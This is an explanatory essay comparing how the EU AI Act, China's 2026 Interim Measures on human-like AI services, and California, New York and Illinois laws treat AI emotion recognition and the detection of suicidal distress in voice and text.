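The boundary between emotion and illness is also unclear. Pain and fatigue do not count as emotions under the Act. The guidelines say that identifying whether someone is sick is not emotion recognition, yet they treat detecting depression at work as banned. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* calls the scope of the definition and of the exceptions "not entirely straightforward". A voice test for depression like Kintsugi's would presumably be banned if an employer used it on staff, even though it estimates a medical condition.

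The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle such questions.

### Customers, companions and callers

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not prohibit all emotion recognition. Outside work and education, the Act classifies these systems as high-risk. Companies may sell them if the developers manage risks, use suitable data, keep records and provide for human oversight.

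Developers must also achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and declare it in the instructions for use. The Act sets no minimum and does not specify whether accuracy is measured against what the person felt or what observers perceived. This matters because El-Tawil and colleagues' model matched observers' arousal ratings far better than the speakers' own. A developer could declare only the agreement with observers, even though the Act's definition refers to the person's emotions. Technical standards could address this by requiring developers to name the source of their labels.

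The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (May 2026) classify call-centre software as high-risk if it infers customers' anger from their tone so that it can transfer them to a person. They also include a smartwatch that infers its wearer's mood and suggests improvements, even if nobody else sees the results.

The draft does not classify language-based companion chatbots as high-risk in themselves, but they can become high-risk if their provider intends them to infer emotions from biometric data, for instance during voice or video calls. Because the provider's stated purpose matters, a feature advertised as responding to users' emotions is more likely to meet the definition than a general audio model that sometimes picks up a tremor in a user's voice, which may fall outside it.

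These rules can allow advertisers more freedom than employers who are trying to protect their staff. A company can infer emotions from customers' voice messages to personalise advertisements without breaching the ban in Article 5(1)(f), but an employer that monitored its staff's voices for depression would breach it. The Act's separate bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people could still apply to the advertiser.

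The ban also does not cover software that analyses the voices of people calling emergency services, even if it unavoidably picks up staff voices. The organisation using the software must make sure employees do not suffer as a result.

### The duty to inform and the 2026 delay

Article 50(3) requires an organisation that uses an emotion recognition system to tell the people exposed to it that the system is operating. Systems that the law permits for detecting, preventing or investigating crimes are exempt.

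DeepAffex's *EU AI Act Notice* shows how one supplier presents this duty to its customers. The company's software estimates anxiety and mental stress from video of the face, and the notice instructs customers to treat these features as emotion recognition when they use them to infer emotions. It also describes the outputs as estimates rather than diagnoses, and forbids customers from using them as the sole basis for decisions that significantly affect a person. This guidance is useful because someone who learns only that a system is analysing their emotions does not know how often it is wrong.

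In July 2026, the EU delayed the AI Act's high-risk duties through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. Cooley reports that the law was published on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the duties were due to begin. They will now apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027, according to Leaseurope, and to systems built into products from 2 August 2028. The Act lists emotion recognition as a stand-alone high-risk use, so the earlier date applies to most detectors.

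Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) confirms that the duty to inform has applied since 2 August 2026, as scheduled. The only extension it mentions gives systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to mark AI-generated content. The European Commission approved the text of its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) less than two weeks before the duty began, so companies had little time to study them.

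For 16 months, a company that infers emotions from its customers' voices must tell them so but does not yet have to meet the Act's accuracy requirement. The ban on inferring emotions at work and in education remains in force during this period.

### One sentence, spoken and typed

The definition depends on biometric data, so the same sentence can fall inside or outside the rules. The table shows how the Commission's interpretation applies to a user who tells an assistant "I'm fine".

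| What the system does | Emotion recognition under the AI Act? |
|---|---|
| Infers fear from the tremor in the voice | Yes |
| Infers sadness from the typed words and earlier messages | No |
| Infers anxiety from the rhythm of the typing | Yes |
| Transcribes the speech and infers sadness from the transcript | Probably not |
| Notes that the voice is shaking and infers no emotion | No |
| Infers from the voice that the user is exhausted | No, because fatigue is a physical state |

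The guidelines do not discuss transcripts, but they treat the content of written text as non-biometric. A transcript preserves little besides the content of speech, so a developer could probably avoid the high-risk duties by converting speech to text first.

The fifth row shows a possible loophole. The Act does not count detecting a raised voice or a whisper as emotion recognition unless the system uses it to infer an emotion. A developer might write a rule that shows a crisis line whenever a voice shakes, without producing the label "afraid". But the rule makes sense only if a shaking voice indicates fear or distress. The guidelines already warn companies not to avoid the ban by calling an emotion an "attitude", and a regulator might reject this rule for the same reason.

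The courts could also reject the Commission's interpretation. Article 5(1)(f) refers to AI systems that infer emotions and does not mention biometric data. The Commission limits the ban to biometric data to keep it consistent with the rest of the Act. If the Court of Justice took the wording literally, the ban would also cover an employer that used AI to infer workers' moods from their emails.

A court could also read the AI Act more narrowly. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) counts data as biometric only if they allow or confirm someone's unique identification. The AI Act's definition omits this condition, and the European Commission concludes that any biometric data used for emotion recognition are covered. However, the Commission's *Recital 14* page shows that the Act also calls for interpreting "biometric data" in light of the GDPR's definition. If a court restored the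 condition on that basis, a system that stored only loudness and average pitch might escape the rules, because those measurements may be too crude to identify anyone.

### Does the evidence support the line between voice and text?

The recital's three scientific objections apply to text as well as voice. Text models are unreliable when judged against writers' own labels, they lack specificity because they label neutral posts as emotional, and they generalise poorly across languages and dialects.

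Systems that infer emotion from the voice probably do worse. In the Interspeech contest, even the best systems disagreed with listeners more than half the time, and there is even less evidence that they match what speakers feel. But the studies used different labels and different data, so they do not show how large the gap is. Nor do they justify regulating one channel as scientifically doubtful while exempting the other.

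There are better arguments for treating voice and text differently. People have much less control over a tremor in their voice than over their choice of words, so analysing a voice can reveal something they did not mean to share. A rule for all text would also cover ordinary software that sorts product reviews or complaints. A typed statement such as "I'm going to kill myself tonight" discloses danger directly, so a system can act on it without inferring an emotion.

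The privacy argument is weaker for chatbots because people may write things to a chatbot that they would never say aloud, and months of such messages can reveal more than a few seconds of speech. In comments to the Dutch data-protection authority, the privacy group EPIC lists text alongside audio and video as a possible source for emotion recognition systems.

### Data-protection law covers both channels

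The GDPR applies to both typed and spoken messages. It gives extra protection to special categories of data, such as health or ethnic origin, but does not list emotions among them. An inference that a user is suicidal would probably count as health data, while an inference of annoyance probably would not. An inference of distress falls between the two, and developers have to decide how to treat it before they know what caused the distress.

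Data-protection regulators warned about emotion analysis before the AI Act became law. In 2021, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor jointly called for a general ban on inferring emotions with AI, with exceptions for specified uses such as health and research. The AI Act's ban is much narrower. In 2022, the United Kingdom's Information Commissioner's Office warned organisations that emotion analysis was immature and could discriminate. It said it had not yet seen any emotion analysis technology that satisfied data-protection law.

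The clearest case of enforcement also came in 2022, when Hungary's data-protection authority fined Budapest Bank 250 million forints for using software to estimate customers' emotions from recorded calls. The bank used the results to help decide which dissatisfied customers to call back first. The authority objected that the bank had not properly informed its customers and had no valid legal basis for the analysis. It did not need to determine how accurate the software was, so the case provides little evidence about whether such inferences are valid.

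### China's duty to respond to distress

On 10 April 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China and four other government bodies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services, which took effect on 15 July. The measures cover services that imitate a person's personality, thinking and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction by text, images, audio or video. Customer service, question answering, work assistants and education are exempt if they do not involve such interaction.

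Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) concludes that the Measures are unlikely to extend to companies based abroad. The Measures do not mention foreign providers, unlike China's earlier regulation on generative AI.

City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese law firm's translation of the full text, sets out the main duty in Article 13. Providers must promptly identify safety risks to users and respond to them, while protecting users' privacy. The response depends on what the provider discovers:

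- If a user shows extreme mood swings, the provider must promptly generate content that calms the user and encourages them to seek help.
- If a user clearly shows a life-threatening situation, such as carrying out self-harm or suicide, the provider must intervene, for instance by offering assistance, and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. The same applies if the user is suffering or has already suffered a major financial loss.

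This arrangement fits the evidence fairly well. Mood is a weak predictor of suicide, and a calming reply does little harm if the detector is wrong. Contacting someone is far more intrusive, and it requires a clear sign of danger. Financial loss is a less obvious reason to alert a relative, particularly when the user is an adult who may want to keep it private, although an early call could stop a fraud.

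Under a separate rule, a provider that discovers a user is becoming excessively dependent or addicted must remind them, with a pop-up or similar notice, that AI is generating the conversation. This again requires the provider to infer the user's state. Users must also receive a reminder after every two hours of continuous use, but this only requires tracking time.

### From the draft to the final text

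The Cyberspace Administration of China had published a draft for comment on 27 December 2025. The draft, *国家互联网信息办公室关于《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见的通知* (2025), contained a more explicit duty to infer emotions and also required human involvement.

| Subject | Draft | Final Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion | Assess users' emotions and dependence, and intervene in cases of extreme emotion or addiction | Respond to extreme mood swings with calming content |
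| Suicide and self-harm | A person takes over the conversation, and the provider notifies a guardian or emergency contact | The provider intervenes and notifies a guardian or emergency contact |
| Danger to property | Calming reply and professional help, with a notice to the emergency contact if the user is elderly | For major losses, intervention and a notice for users of any age |
| Contact details at registration | Required for minors and elderly people | Required for all users |
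| Fines | No amounts given | 10,000 to 200,000 yuan |

The final text no longer orders providers to assess every user's emotions. In practice they still have to look for emotional signs, because they can't respond to an extreme mood swing without noticing it. Xinhua (2026), the state news agency, summarised the new rules as requiring platforms "to detect emotional distress". The change gives providers more freedom in how they do this. For example, they could wait for users to describe their feelings instead of scoring the mood of every message.

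Dropping the requirement for a human to take over the conversation probably matters more. That person could have found out that the user was writing a novel or quoting a song before anyone alerted the family. The final Measures neither require nor forbid such a check. Requiring it would have been expensive, because detectors produce many flags even when real cases are rare, but without the requirement a provider can notify a relative based only on a classifier's output.

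### No accuracy standard in China

The Measures set no minimum sensitivity, specificity or precision. The nearest equivalents are requirements that providers promptly find and correct systematic errors and assess safety. Providers must carry out a safety assessment before launching a service, after major changes, and when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 active users a month. The assessment must cover how they identify users in extreme situations and how they intervene.

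Provincial regulators review these reports every year and can inspect a company on site. They could use this process to demand error rates, but the text does not require them to, and it does not require independent tests.

This gap could have serious consequences because suicidal intent is rare. With the detector and base rate from the earlier ChatGPT example, if every flag led to a notice, about seven in eight notices would alarm the family or friends of someone who was not in danger. The Measures set no error limit that would prevent this. A careful provider would rely on the word "clearly" and set a much higher threshold for notices than for calming replies.

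The penalties may push providers the other way. If a violation endangers someone's life or health and harm results, the fine is between 100,000 and 200,000 yuan (about $15,000 to $30,000). The Measures set no specific penalty for a mistaken notice, although the general fines or privacy law might apply. These fines are small for a large company, so the power to suspend a service is probably the stronger threat.

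Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticise the Measures for classifying vulnerable users by a single criterion and propose adding mental condition as another. This could protect adults in crisis, whom the rules for minors and elderly people don't cover. But providers would have to learn each user's mental condition, and inferring it from conversations would introduce the same errors at an earlier stage. Asking users would be more accurate for those willing to answer.

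### California and New York

The American laws for companion chatbots respond to what users say about suicide rather than to their moods. Xin (2026) compares China's draft with the New York and California laws in *价值嵌入与程序防御* and attributes the difference to their aims. In Xin's account, the American laws leave the relationship with a chatbot to the user's choice and intervene only in extreme cases such as suicide and self-harm. The Chinese approach treats users as vulnerable within such relationships and regulates them more actively.

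New York's law, which took effect on 5 November 2025, requires operators of AI companions to have a protocol for making "reasonable efforts" to detect and address users' expressions of suicidal ideation or self-harm. When the system detects such an expression, it must refer the user to a crisis service such as the 988 line.

New York's law mentions "emotional recognition algorithms" in its definition of a companion, and describes them as AI that interprets emotional signals in text, audio or video. It thus groups together the channels that the EU separates. The law uses the term only to define which products it covers. Operators must act when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm, so they can comply without using emotion recognition.

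Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 243 has required operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express any of these to a crisis service, and operators must publish details of the protocol on their websites.

SB 243 also requires operators to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation". This is the closest any of these laws comes to a standard of validity for detecting danger in a conversation, but SB 243 does not define the methods or set a permitted error rate. The requirement appears among the rules on annual reporting, so it may govern how operators count cases rather than how their chatbots detect them.

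Clinicians have well-studied ways of measuring suicidal ideation, mainly questionnaires and interviews in which they ask the person directly. Evidence that a questionnaire works does not show that a classifier can get the same answer from a chat. An operator would have a stronger case if it compared its classifier with clinicians' judgments on a random sample of its own conversations, as the Ash researchers did.

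From 1 July 2027, operators must report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they issued and which protocols they use. They do not have to report how many referrals were mistaken or how many cases they missed. If a company doubled its referrals by lowering its threshold, the office could not tell from the number alone whether the company had helped more people or shown more needless messages.

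### Illinois forbids detection in therapy

Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, enacted in August 2025, allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy. They may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, communicate therapeutically with clients, or "detect emotions or mental states". They may use AI for administrative work and, with conditions, for some supporting tasks.

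Illinois's ban on therapists using emotion detectors doesn't depend on biometric data, so it covers typed messages as well as voices. It also has no exception for accurate systems.

The Illinois law is partly meant to stop software from replacing a clinician's judgment, which is reasonable given how often detectors disagree with the people they assess. But if courts read its wording literally, it may also prevent useful safeguards like Cerebral's detector, which sends patients' likely crisis messages to specialists. Suicidal thinking is arguably a mental state, so a similar system could be unlawful in Illinois if a licensed professional relied on it. A court might instead treat it as permissible support, since a person reads every flagged message.

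The Act does not apply to a general chatbot that does not offer therapy, so such a chatbot may infer distress in Illinois with no clinician involved. The Act bars therapists from using the same software, even though they could check the result with the patient.

### The laws compared

| Law | Trigger | Permitted signal | Required action | Proof of validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, work and education | Inferring emotions from biometric data | Written words; biometric data only for medical or safety reasons | Do not use the system outside the exceptions | No accuracy figure; therapeutic systems need a CE mark |
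| EU AI Act, other settings | Inferring emotions from biometric data | Any, with extra duties for biometric data | Inform people; high-risk duties from December 2027 | "Appropriate" accuracy, which the developer declares |
| China's Interim Measures | Extreme mood swings, clear danger to life, or major financial loss | Any | Calming content for mood swings; intervention and a notice for the rest | Safety assessment with no accuracy threshold |
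| California's SB 243 | User expresses suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm | Any | Refer to a crisis service; publish the protocol | "Evidence-based methods", undefined |
| New York's companion law | User expresses suicidal ideation or self-harm | Any | Detect it and refer to a crisis service | "Reasonable efforts" |
| Illinois's therapy law | A licensed professional uses AI in therapy | None for emotions or mental states | Do not let AI detect them | None would make detection lawful |

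A user who says "I'm fine" in a shaking voice would therefore get different treatment in different places. In the EU, a consumer assistant may infer that the user is afraid, provided the company running it has told the user that it analyses emotions. In China, a companion service would have to respond only if the tremor amounted to an extreme mood swing, which seems doubtful for one sentence. In California and New York, the duty to refer the user probably would not arise, because the words express no suicidal thoughts. A therapist in Illinois could not let software draw any conclusion from the tremor, but could ask the user about it after hearing it.

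If the user instead typed a plan to die that night, the American companion laws would require a referral and the Chinese Measures would require notifying the emergency contact. The EU's emotion rules would neither require nor forbid offering a crisis line, because they do not apply when a system acts on written words.

### Penalties and enforcement

The EU's ban carries the largest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. New York's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 for each day of a violation, and Illinois can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation.

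California's SB 243 lets anyone who suffers an actual injury from a violation sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. These lawsuits could test whether a detector was good enough, because a company would have to explain in court what its protocol detected and why it missed a particular message. But they would tend to involve missed cases, because a family that lost someone has a strong reason to sue, while a user who received an unnecessary hotline number would struggle to show any injury.

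No authority seems to have published a fine for breaching the AI Act's ban on emotion inference, and no penalty under the Chinese or American companion rules is well known yet. China's Measures had been in force for less than five months by early December 2026, and California's first annual reports are not due until July 2027.
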